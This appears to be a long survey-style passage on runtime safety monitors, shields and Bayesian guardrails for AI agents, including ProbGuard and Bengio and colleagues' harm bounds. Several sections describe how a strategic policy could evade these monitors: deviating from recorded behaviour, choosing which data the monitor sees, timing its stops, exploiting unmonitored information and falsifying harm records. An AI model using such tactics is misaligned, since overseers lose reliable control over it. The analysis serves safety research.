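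The heating test comes closest to testing a hostile controller. The room must stay between 19 and 21 °C and starts at 19.01 °C, with an outside temperature of −1 °C, while the controller keeps proposing to leave the heater off. The temperature left this range in 0.98% of a million simulated runs. It would have done so in 0.82% of runs with the advisor alone, so most of the risk was unavoidable and the controller added 0.16 percentage points. This controller is dangerous but not strategic, because it always proposes the same action and doesn't time its proposals to suit the supervisor's rule.

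The simulated quadrotor with random inputs had no violations in 100,000 runs, which suggests a true risk below about 0.003%, far less than the permitted 1%. This is probably partly because the supervisor assumed worst-case vehicle behavior, both past and present, and allowed for a position error of ε, while the actual vehicle accelerated at random.

Because of this caution, the supervisors rejected 7% to 8% of the trained network's inputs in simulation, even though the network had tracked the vehicle without a single violation in 10,000 unsupervised runs. On the real quadrotor, the same network left the permitted band when it flew unsupervised, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to differences between the training simulation and the physical machine. With the supervisors in place, the quadrotor stayed within the band, but the advisor controlled it nearly all the time.

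On the real quadrotor, each check took about 3 to 4 milliseconds on average, which was fast enough for real-time use because the system needed an input every 100 milliseconds. The calculations done in advance took about 1.2 hours for the east–west rule and 5.2 hours for the more complex north–south rule.

None of these experiments tested the worst case for either player. In the 2023 simulations and the real flights, the vehicle followed a clover-shaped path. Zhong and colleagues explain that a worst-case strategy for the vehicle is difficult to design, and they rely on the theorem to cover it. Because the theorem has a gap, the worst case is worth testing. The finite model makes this feasible, since the advisor's calculation already finds a worst disturbance for each state and input. The supervisor's only memory is the product C_k, so an engineer could divide its range into small intervals,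 add it to the state, and approximate the most damaging sequence of proposals. In the rotor example, this calculation would find the repeated manoeuvre immediately, whereas a controller that proposed it only occasionally could pass thousands of simulated runs.

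## Risk estimates learned from the policy's own data

A monitor for a language model that does household tasks has to learn about risk from recorded runs, because nobody has transition probabilities for such an agent the way engineers have equations for a quadrotor. The policy produced those runs, so it had some control over what the monitor learned. ProSh has this weakness because it learns a cost estimate from the agent's experience. Two other recent monitors learn transition probabilities instead of costs. One estimates how the agent usually behaves, and the other estimates how the environment responds to each action.

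### A Markov chain fitted to past runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a monitor for language-model agents. An operator sets it up and runs it as follows.

1. An expert picks a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. The answers together form an abstract state.
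2. The operator records the agent at work and counts how often each abstract state follows each other one. The counts give a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices: every state has fixed probabilities for the next state.
3. While the agent runs, the monitor computes the probability that a run from the current state never becomes unsafe. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

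In the kitchen example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that started with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, so the chain gives this transition a probability of about 0.17. Some possible transitions may never occur in the recordings. To avoid treating them as impossible, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of each:

$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

Here n_ij is the number of recorded steps from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of recorded steps from i, and k_i is the number of next states the expert considers possible from i.

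The threshold θ is a minimum probability of staying safe, so θ = 0.9 corresponds to a risk limit of 0.1. ProbGuard can respond by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt, but the agent can ignore the warning.

### What the learning guarantee promises

Wang and colleagues prove that if the operator records enough runs, the estimate is probably approximately correct (PAC). That is, for a chosen error ε and a chosen failure probability δ,

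$$\Pr\big(|\hat p_{\text{safe}}-p_{\text{safe}}|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where p_safe is the true probability of staying safe and the outer probability is over the recordings. The number of visits needed to each state grows with 1/ε². It also grows with the square of a conditioning number, which measures how much small errors in single transitions can change the probability of reaching a distant state.

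For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving tasks would need far more, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time and the conditioning number reaches 10 million to 100 million. For the driving tasks, Wang and colleagues drop the imaginary observations and accept a guarantee for one property at a time, which takes 185 to 1,016 runs.

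They recorded 30 runs per scenario. They say this is too few to certify anything, but they wanted to see whether the monitor would be useful anyway. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, requires 185 runs for a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence. With 30 runs, the margin is about 0.25, so a measured 90% chance of staying safe could be as low as 65%.

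### Tests on a car and a household agent

The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios the car broke a traffic law or crashed, and ProbGuard raised an alarm before every violation. With θ = 0.3, the alarms came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and safe runs caused none. The shortest of these warnings was less than the 0.1 seconds a single check took. With θ = 0.7, the earliest alarm came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the longer warning is nearly useless because the monitor also raised an alarm in all of the safe scenarios.

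The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The table gives averages over its tasks.

| Response to low predicted safety | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
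| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevented most of the harm but also kept the agent from doing most of its work. Warnings gave a better trade-off, since the agent completed about 80% as many tasks with only a third as many unsafe runs. However, 14.1% of runs were still unsafe, more than the 10% that θ = 0.9 suggests. Checks took under 50 milliseconds once the monitor had stored the probabilities for every abstract state.

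So even with very little data, ProbGuard can help with an agent that makes honest mistakes, but none of the agents in these tests was trying to get past it.

### An agent that stops behaving as recorded

Wang and colleagues call ProbGuard "policy-agnostic" because it makes no assumption about how the agent selects actions. This is true of the software, which needs only a sequence of states and worked on both Apollo and the household agent. It is not true of the chain. If π(a | s) is how often the recorded agent chose action a in state s, the recordings estimate

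$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

and a different π gives a different chain. The PAC guarantee compares the fitted chain with the true chain *of the recorded agent*. It does not apply to an agent that behaves differently.

Suppose the drone's operator records the reward-seeking policy long enough for the chain to be exact, then sets θ = 0.9. The highest risk in the chain during the day is 0.032, after a gusty start, so the monitor never intervenes. Now the policy switches to taking the short route on every flight. The weather and the number of parcels look the same as before, so the predicted risks don't change, but the true risk rises to 0.131, the same as with no monitor. Recording more runs would not have helped, because the chain was already exact.

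The expert could add the chosen route to the abstract state. The recordings would then contain no short flights in gusts, and an operator who treats unfamiliar states as dangerous would get an alarm. But the policy could still depart from its recorded behavior later in the run, in a way the current state does not reveal.

An honest agent changes its behaviour under this monitor too, because warnings are meant to make it act differently. Wang and colleagues record all runs before deployment and don't update the chain afterwards, so after the first warning the chain still describes how the agent behaves without warnings.

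The guarantee does hold in the narrower case where the agent behaves exactly as recorded and stopping it is harmless. If the predicted safety at the start is below θ, the monitor stops the agent at once. Otherwise, the risk without a monitor is at most 1 − θ + ε (with probability 1 − δ), and stopping some runs early can only reduce it.

Other methods of this kind have the same limitation: a good fit to past runs is evidence about future runs only if the agent has no reason to change its behavior. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to agents' runs and tests the fit by comparing the time to success in the chain with the time in the recorded runs. The chains passed for all seven agent frameworks. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from runs and uses them to predict failures and stop agents early.

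Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) treat estimation error more cautiously in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. Their monitor learns a range for each transition probability and reports the highest risk over all models within those ranges. This protects against errors from having too little data, but they still assume that one fixed distribution describes the system's behaviour. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow around past behaviour, which makes the monitor less reliable if the behaviour changes.

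An alternative to estimating risk from the agent's record is to question the agent directly. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a known environment, asks the language model what it would do in each state it can reach, and builds a Markov chain from the answers. This method assumes that the model always responds the same way to the same description of a state, which can fail if the agent remembers earlier steps or can tell the test from real work.

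The other alternative is to model the choices without assigning them probabilities. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a plane that is about to land while vehicles move near the runway. No one has good data on how the drivers decide, so the model only lists what they can do. The monitor uses noisy sensor readings to compute the highest risk over all the choices the drivers could have made. Tracking every possibility directly can take exponential memory, but the paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

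A monitor that never uses the agent's past behavior can't be misled by it, but it raises more false alarms. If the designer measures the drone's risk by V_max, the monitor reports a risk of 0.131 at the depot, before a careful pilot has done anything. Someone also still has to supply the probabilities for the random events in the model.

### Estimating only the environment's part

Brorholt and colleagues estimate those probabilities while the agent learns its task. They assume the designer knows which next states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. Their method counts outcomes separately for each action in each state. The agent's habits therefore affect how much data there is about an action, but not how often each outcome follows it on average, as long as the state includes everything relevant. After a set number of episodes, usually 1,000, the method updates the estimates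 and recomputes the shield, which uses the threshold rule with a fallback.

The simplest estimator produces a single probability for each transition. It adds imaginary observations of every possible outcome (nine of each in the experiments) to the real ones, then calculates the share that had the outcome in question. Its drawback is that it doesn't record whether an estimate is based on five tries or five thousand.

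A second estimator therefore puts an interval around this number. With D(s, a) tries of action a in state s, and K transitions to estimate in the whole model, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2\,D(s,a)}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \delta_T=\frac{\delta}{K}$$

Each interval misses the true probability with probability at most δ_T. By a union bound, the chance that at least one of the K intervals misses is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ. If δ = 0.1 and K = 100, δ_T is 0.001, and it takes 380 tries of an action to get a margin of 0.1 and 38,000 to get a margin of 0.01.

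The third estimator starts with a prior interval and moves its ends towards the observed frequencies. It narrows faster than the Hoeffding interval but has no guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues use it as their default.

A shield can use either the upper or the lower end of a risk interval. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it can block an action for lack of data, and then no one collects the data that would clear it. Brorholt and colleagues get around this by having the agent take a random action in 5% of steps, whether or not the shield would allow it, so nothing limits the risk during training.

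*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* avoids that problem by learning from one fixed dataset collected by an earlier policy. It proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the robust shield allows has a true best-case risk within the threshold, provided every state has such an action. Here δ, which was 0.1 in the experiments, is the chance that the dataset as a whole is misleading, and a misleading dataset can cause the same mistake in every later run. Like the other threshold rules, this one ignores past risk.

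Those experiments repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times on each of four benchmarks. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of results with the shield were better on average than the typical result without it, at every dataset size.

### Results in five small environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested their adaptive shield in environments with between 202 and 2,000 states, and repeated each training run 100 times. The threshold θ was 0.05, the fallback margin κ was 0.01, and the shield normally looked 100 steps ahead. The table shows how often the final policy produced an unsafe episode at each shield update frequency.

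| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: keep clear of another plane | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Antlion: get past a predator | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Sinkholes: reach goals between holes | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads: choose a safe or a profitable road | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gravity: visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

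Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of crossroads episodes and 99.2% of gravity episodes, so the adaptive shield prevented many unsafe episodes. It also reduced reward considerably. In the gravity environment, the policy was unsafe in a similar share of episodes (4.5%) with a shield that used the true probabilities, and it earned more than twice as much reward as with the adaptive shield.

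The length of the look-ahead was just as important. In the crossroads environment, the roads are 100 steps long, and the profitable one carries a small risk at every step. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take that road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same rate as without a shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

In the aircraft environment, the final policy exceeded the 5% threshold at every update frequency. Surprisingly, robust estimates did not make it safer than optimistic ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early and uses it often, which narrows the intervals along that route. Less familiar routes have wide intervals, so they look worse. The shield, which was mostly using its fallback, then keeps the agent on the mediocre route even if a safer one exists.

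### Choosing what the monitor gets to see

A strategic policy could produce this effect deliberately. Suppose the limit is 5%, route A has a risk of 8% and route B has a risk of 1%. A shield with accurate estimates would block A and allow B. But suppose the policy flies A 50 times and never flies B. With δ_T = 0.001, the upper end of the interval is about 36% for A and still 100% for B. Neither route meets the limit, so the fallback applies and permits only actions within κ of the best one, which is A. The robust shield therefore forces the policy to take the more dangerous route until random exploration supplies enough data about B.

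The intervals in this example are correct. The robust shield never classifies a dangerous action as safe, and without a fallback it would have blocked both routes.

Optimistic shields fail more directly, because the policy benefits from every gap in the data. Such a shield allows even an action that nearly always causes disaster until the policy has tried it several times. With the same δ_T and a limit of 20%, the lower end of the interval rises above the limit only after six tries, even if all six end in disaster. If the method updates the shield every 1,000 episodes, the policy could take that action in every episode until the next update.

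### Stopping at a lucky moment

The policy also chooses how many times to try each action, which can make the monitor's intervals unreliable. The policy can't control the outcome each time it takes an action in a given state, but it can stop taking that action after a run of good outcomes. The monitor then computes its interval from a sample that can make the action look safer than it is.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of cards is fixed in advance. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that looking at the data to decide when to stop is a well-known form of "p-hacking". If someone computes an ordinary 95% interval at each of ten evenly spaced points during data collection, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single interval. If they keep doing this with unlimited data, an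 interval will eventually miss, although this could take an astronomically long time when the error probability is very small.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are *all* correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Such intervals are called time-uniform. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula. For the frequency of an event in n independent tries, it becomes

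$$\eta_n=0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\,\ln(10.4/\delta_T)}{n}}$$

Because the whole series is correct at once, it stays correct wherever in the deck the policy stops, and for whatever reason. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains more generally that a confidence sequence stays valid if people keep looking at the data, while an ordinary interval requires a sample size or stopping rule fixed beforehand.

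After 10,000 tries with δ_T = 0.001, the time-uniform margin is 0.0254, compared with 0.0195 for the Hoeffding margin. The policy can therefore gain about 0.006 per action by timing its stops well. That is small for one decision, but it matters for a monitor with a tight allowance over hundreds of steps.

A better method for rare disasters is given in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020), which constructs confidence sequences for counts of events with several possible outcomes, such as transitions. The method gives each candidate set of probabilities a score that compares how well a weighted average of all the candidates fits the data with how well that candidate does. For the true probabilities, the score starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its current value, so it is a supermartingale. Since the score is also never negative, the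 chance that it ever reaches 1/u is at most u. The method rejects a candidate when its score reaches 1/u, so it rejects the true probabilities with probability at most u.

If an action has had n tries without a disaster, and all candidates start with equal weight, a disaster probability p remains possible as long as

$$(1-p)^n>\frac{u}{n+1}$$

The table compares the methods at an error probability of 0.001 for an action tried 380 times without incident. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses one of them, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for a fixed sample size.

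| Method | Highest risk still possible | Valid whenever the policy stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 10.0% | no |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.0% | no |
| Formula of Howard and colleagues | 12.8% | yes |
| Lindon and Malek | 3.3% | yes |

A monitor that now uses Hoeffding intervals could therefore switch to Lindon and Malek's method to get a valid limit that is also tighter for actions that rarely go wrong. Some other confidence sequences are only approximately valid, and only for large samples. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes these from sequences that hold for every sample size. A safety monitor needs the second kind because it has to rely on its estimates before it has much data.

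None of the monitors here uses a time-uniform bound. Brorholt and colleagues divide δ among the transitions but not among the repeated updates, so their interval guarantee applies to only one update at a time. It also holds only if the policy's earlier results did not influence how often it tried each action. The offline shield uses its dataset only once, which removes the repeated updates, but the policy that collected the data still decided when to stop trying each action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids both problems because its samples come from a simulator and the policy doesn't choose how many are drawn.

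ProbGuard's learning algorithm runs its stopping test after every recorded run and stops the first time the test succeeds. The proof takes its bound from an earlier theorem and does not correct for the repeated tests, so the guarantee depends on whether that theorem covers sample sizes determined by the data. This issue did not arise in the experiments because Wang and colleagues stopped at 30 runs.

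### Information the monitor lacks

Better statistics don't help if the policy can observe something that the monitor's state leaves out. Suppose the drone's monitor doesn't record the weather. During the learning period, the policy takes the short route 10,000 times, always in calm air. The monitor estimates a risk of 1%, and even with a time-uniform margin, its upper bound is 4%. Once the operator trusts the short route, the policy takes it in gusts, where the risk is 30%. The bound fails because the policy chose the conditions in which the monitor collected its data.

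Brorholt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the monitor knows the full state. That assumption is reasonable for a small grid but much harder to defend for a language-model agent, which has read the whole conversation while the monitor reduces its situation to a few yes-or-no answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of abstract states.

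An operator can reduce the problem by not letting the policy choose the data. For example, a trusted component could order the short route at random moments and count only those flights. The policy then can't reserve the short route for calm air. But if it has a weather forecast, it can still keep the drone in the depot on gusty days until the learning period ends.

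## A Bayesian guardrail for a world the monitor does not fully know

A monitor that relies on a single estimate of the world is weakest where the policy has made that estimate wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor, called a guardrail, that keeps several hypotheses about the world and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. The guardrail rejects an action if harm is too likely under a hypothesis that is still plausible.

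They explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the right member may be outvoted. If it instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the right member's. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for when it may ignore a theory.

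### Three hypotheses about a corridor

Suppose the drone's operator doesn't know how much traffic uses the corridor on the short route. The drone can look into the corridor from the depot, and each time it either sees an aircraft or doesn't. The operator considers three hypotheses and gives each a prior, which is its probability before any evidence.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of an aircraft per look | Collision risk of the short route | Probability after 10 looks, 2 aircraft | Probability after 20 looks, 3 aircraft |
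|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.551 | 0.814 |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.399 | 0.184 |
| Busy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

The last two columns are posteriors, the probabilities given the data D. They follow from Bayes' rule,

$$P(i\mid D)=\frac{P(i)\,P_i(D)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(D)}$$

where P(i) is the prior of hypothesis i and P_i(D) is the probability of the data if i is true.

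Averaging the estimated risk over the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, is reliable only if the policy knows no more than the guardrail. If the guardrail rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a limit C of 0.1, it would allow the short route after ten looks, when this average is 0.04. But a policy that already knows how busy the corridor is could propose the short route only when the corridor is busy. Every such proposal would carry a risk of 0.30, while the guardrail would still compute 0.04.

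### The two bounds

Bengio and colleagues give one bound for independent data and another for data that may depend on what came before. We write x for the current situation together with the proposed action, and P_i(harm | x, D) for the probability of harm under hypothesis i.

If the observations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, the guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability:

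$$\tilde\imath=\arg\max_i\; P(i\mid D)\,P_i(\text{harm}\mid x,D)$$

With enough independent data, the true hypothesis becomes the most probable one and stays so. From then on, the harm probability under the chosen hypothesis is at least as high as the true harm probability, because the chosen hypothesis has at least as large a product of posterior and harm probability as the true hypothesis, but no larger a posterior.

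But nobody can tell when that point has come. After ten looks, the three products are 0.006, 0.020 and 0.015, so the guardrail picks the mixed hypothesis and estimates a risk of 0.05. If the corridor is busy, this estimate is a sixth of the true risk. Independence is also a poor assumption when a policy decides what to try next.

The bound for dependent data uses a set of hypotheses. Rank them from most to least probable, and keep hypothesis i if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Call the resulting set I_α(D), and let an asterisk mark the true hypothesis. If α < δ·P(∗), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

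$$P_*(\text{harm}\mid x,D_t)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I_\alpha(D_t)}P_i(\text{harm}\mid x,D_t)\qquad\text{for all times } t \text{ and all } x$$

The proof rests on a supermartingale, like the confidence sequences of Lindon and Malek.

1. Because the true hypothesis generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior is a supermartingale.
2. The number starts at 1/P(∗), so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δ·P(∗)) is at most δ. Otherwise, as Bengio and colleagues put it in financial terms, someone could make a profit on average from a stock whose expected price never rises.
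3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis therefore stays above α forever. Any hypothesis with a posterior above α belongs to the set, because the total it is compared with is at most 1.

In the corridor example, the smallest prior is 0.2. For δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.02, so let it be 0.01. After ten looks, the busy hypothesis still has a probability of 5%, so it stays in the set, the estimated risk is 0.30, and the guardrail rejects the short route. After twenty looks, its probability is 0.2%, so the guardrail drops it, estimates a risk of 0.05 and allows the flight. If the corridor is busy, the probability that the guardrail ever drops the busy hypothesis is at most 0.01/0.2, or 5%.

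Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't need a set. It divides the largest product by δ·P(∗). After ten looks, this gives a bound of about 1.0, which rules nothing out.

Both main bounds assume a finite or countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one with a positive prior. The dependent-data bound also requires the designer to know roughly how small that prior might be, because α depends on it. Each hypothesis must assign a probability to harm, and the guardrail must compute the posteriors exactly. The designer doesn't have to write a safety rule, but some process has to produce data about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work.

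### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms had a visible list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list of the same length had a 1. The guardrails gave equal priors to 1,024 hypotheses, one for each possible hidden list.

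The bandit exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, which Bengio and colleagues set to the average reward of a typical best arm. The most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. The agent favoured arms with high expected reward. An episode lasted at most 25 choices and ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail rejected every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes for each of several limits C.

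| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | True harm probability | Almost no explosions at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | Posterior-weighted average | No explosions at small C, frequent ones at larger C; usually less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Independent-data bound | Harm under the hypothesis with the largest product | Very cautious, although its assumptions did not hold |
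| Dependent-data bound, α near 0 | Highest harm in a large set of hypotheses | Few explosions, but it rejected almost every arm and earned little |
| Dependent-data bound, α near 1 | Highest harm in a very small set | Frequent explosions; more reward, up to a point |

At C = 0.1 and high α, the extra risk no longer helped because explosions ended too many episodes early. With α in the middle of its range, the guardrail did about as well as the simple average.

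The mathematical guarantee covers only the most cautious end of this range. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires an α below about 0.0001, and there is no guarantee for an α above 0.001. In a separate test with randomly chosen arms, estimates made with a large α were at or above the true risk much more often than the theory guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave an underestimate. The overall rate was high because of the less dangerous arms, which a strategic policy would avoid.

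### Actions chosen by an adversary

The dependent-data bound holds for all actions at once because it fails only if the true hypothesis leaves the set, which depends on the data so far, not on the action under review. While the true hypothesis is in the set, a policy can search every available action and pick the most dangerous one the guardrail allows without exceeding C on that decision.

The policy also influences the data, which is a harder problem. In their illustration for MDPs, Bengio and colleagues let each hypothesis describe the behaviour that produced the data as well as the world. If none of the hypotheses describes a policy that behaves strategically, then the true hypothesis is missing and the bound no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an earlier paper on a cautious learning agent, avoid this problem by using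 hypotheses that describe only how the world responds to actions. The policy's own probabilities then drop out of Bayes' rule. They prove that the limit on how far the true hypothesis can fall holds under every policy, which includes one that knows the truth and picks its experiments to mislead. (The policy must not know the outcome of a chance event in advance, though, just as with declared allowances.)

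Such a policy can still use nearly all of the risk that δ allows. Bengio and colleagues show that their limit on the posterior is nearly tight, using an example in which a single misleading result causes the whole drop. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.2 and gives some result a probability of 0.05, while its only rival makes the result certain. With probability 0.05, the result occurs and cuts the true hypothesis's posterior to about 0.012. Because the two hypotheses agree about everything that can happen afterwards, no later evidence can restore it. An ordinary policy might never run this experiment, but a strategic one would have a strong incentive to. The operator should therefore treat δ as a real probability of failure.

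The assumption that the monitor's hypotheses include the true one is harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and a monitor that considers only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. As the flips continue, the probability the monitor assigns to each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, but always falls again.

A strategic policy could use these swings. Suppose the heads hypothesis gives heads a 60% chance, the tails hypothesis gives it 40%, and some action is dangerous only under the heads hypothesis. With α = 0.01, the guardrail drops the heads hypothesis whenever tails lead by at least 12, and a fair coin is certain to produce such a lead eventually. The policy only has to behave harmlessly until then. Cohen and Hutter's list of hypotheses can include every computable one, which makes it a mild assumption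 that the truth is on the list. But no computer could then calculate the posteriors exactly.

### One decision or many

The limit C applies to each decision separately, so risks just below it add up over many steps, as they do under any threshold that doesn't account for earlier decisions. Bengio and colleagues note that a risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. This accumulation is why the cheating guardrail did badly at C = 0.1 even though it had access to the true risks.

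The failure probability δ, by contrast, counts only once, because the bound covers all times together. Over n decisions, no policy can therefore cause harm with a probability above

$$\delta+n\,C$$

For 25 decisions and a total allowance of 0.1, the operator could choose δ = 0.05 and C = 0.002. With C this small, the guardrail would never allow the short route in the corridor example, because that route's risk is 0.01 even under the quiet hypothesis.

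A ledger would use the allowance more flexibly. The ledger proof in *CASEL* requires each entry to be at least as large as the true expected harm, and the dependent-data bound provides such entries with probability 1 − δ. If the entries in any run can't exceed ν in total, the overall risk is at most ν + δ. After twenty looks into the corridor, each short flight would add an entry of 0.05, so a ledger with ν = 0.1 would allow two flights. The same ledger would allow ten if the operator knew that the corridor was quiet.

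The ledger also depends on what counts as harm. In Bengio and colleagues' MDP example, harm means that the *next* state is harmful. A policy could then damage a rotor now and crash a step later, as it could under the Safe-visor supervisor. Their general definitions can avoid this because they allow the harm probability to be any function of the hypothesis, the context and the data, such as the action's best-case risk over the rest of the run.

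### Where the evidence is thin

A policy gains nothing by withholding evidence about the corridor. Without any looks, the busy hypothesis keeps its prior of 0.2, and the guardrail blocks the short route. When evidence is scarce, dangerous hypotheses stay in the set, so the policy can't make an action look safe just by leaving it untested.

This protection covers a danger only if a hypothesis on the list describes it and that hypothesis has enough prior probability. Suppose a crane may be blocking a shortcut under a bridge, where the drone would certainly hit it. The operator adds this as a fourth hypothesis with a prior of 0.004. It is otherwise identical to the quiet hypothesis, so looking into the corridor cannot distinguish the two, and their relative probability never changes. With α = 0.01, the guardrail ignores the crane from the start and lets the drone fly under the bridge.

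The theorem still holds here, because it covers a true hypothesis with that prior only when α is below 0.0004. But a smaller α also keeps other dangers on the list for longer. With α just below 0.0004, the twenty looks are no longer enough to drop the busy hypothesis. If the next ten looks find one more aircraft, the guardrail can drop it, and from then on blocks only the shortcut. A strategic policy that knows the priors would look for dangers that the designer considered too far-fetched to include at that level.

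Cohen and Hutter use the same mechanism as a general defence against new kinds of disaster. For any event that has never happened, they consider a hypothesis that matches the truth until the event occurs and predicts that everything goes wrong afterwards. Until the event, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the true one does, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true one's. Their agent plans for the worst case among the most probable hypotheses, which together cover a share β of the total probability, and can hand control to a trusted mentor. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.2 and the fraction is 0.01, then β = 0.9999 gives at least a 95% chance that the agent never causes the event before the mentor does.

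Tampering with the evidence raises a similar issue. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses that differ only in whether "harm" means that harm occurred or that someone recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence distinguishes the two, and for a small enough α the set very probably contains both. The guardrail can therefore block an initial attempt to falsify the records if the first hypothesis treats tampering as harmful. If an attempt succeeds anyway, the false records count as evidence for the second hypothesis, and later attempts become easier.

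This caution also makes the guardrail block harmless actions that are new. A hypothesis under which the first use of a new tool ends in disaster fits past data just as well as one under which the tool works. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems and suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) develop that suggestion in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a reward of −L possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is never the first to trigger an event that a short enough computer program can recognise. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the program, so ruling out a catastrophe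 that takes ten more bits to describe requires an L about a thousand times larger. The agent also learns to perform roughly as well as its best mentor or better, while the share of time it spends under a mentor's control goes to zero.

This result applies to an agent whose designer built the caution into its goals, not to an untrusted policy running behind a monitor. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that even for the cautious agent, the method is not computable, it rules out some beneficial actions the mentors could never perform, and the agent might build a successor without the same restraint.

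### A trained predictor in place of exact posteriors

Outside toy problems, a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power can make these estimates approach the exact values without unlimited data. That is an advantage over many safety methods, which tend to get worse as AI becomes more capable. But computing power can't replace missing evidence. Bengio also asks how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

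An estimator that develops its own goals might help a dangerous policy get past the monitor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger of an estimator developing goals. It proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, describes such a predictor as having no incentive to influence what happens next.

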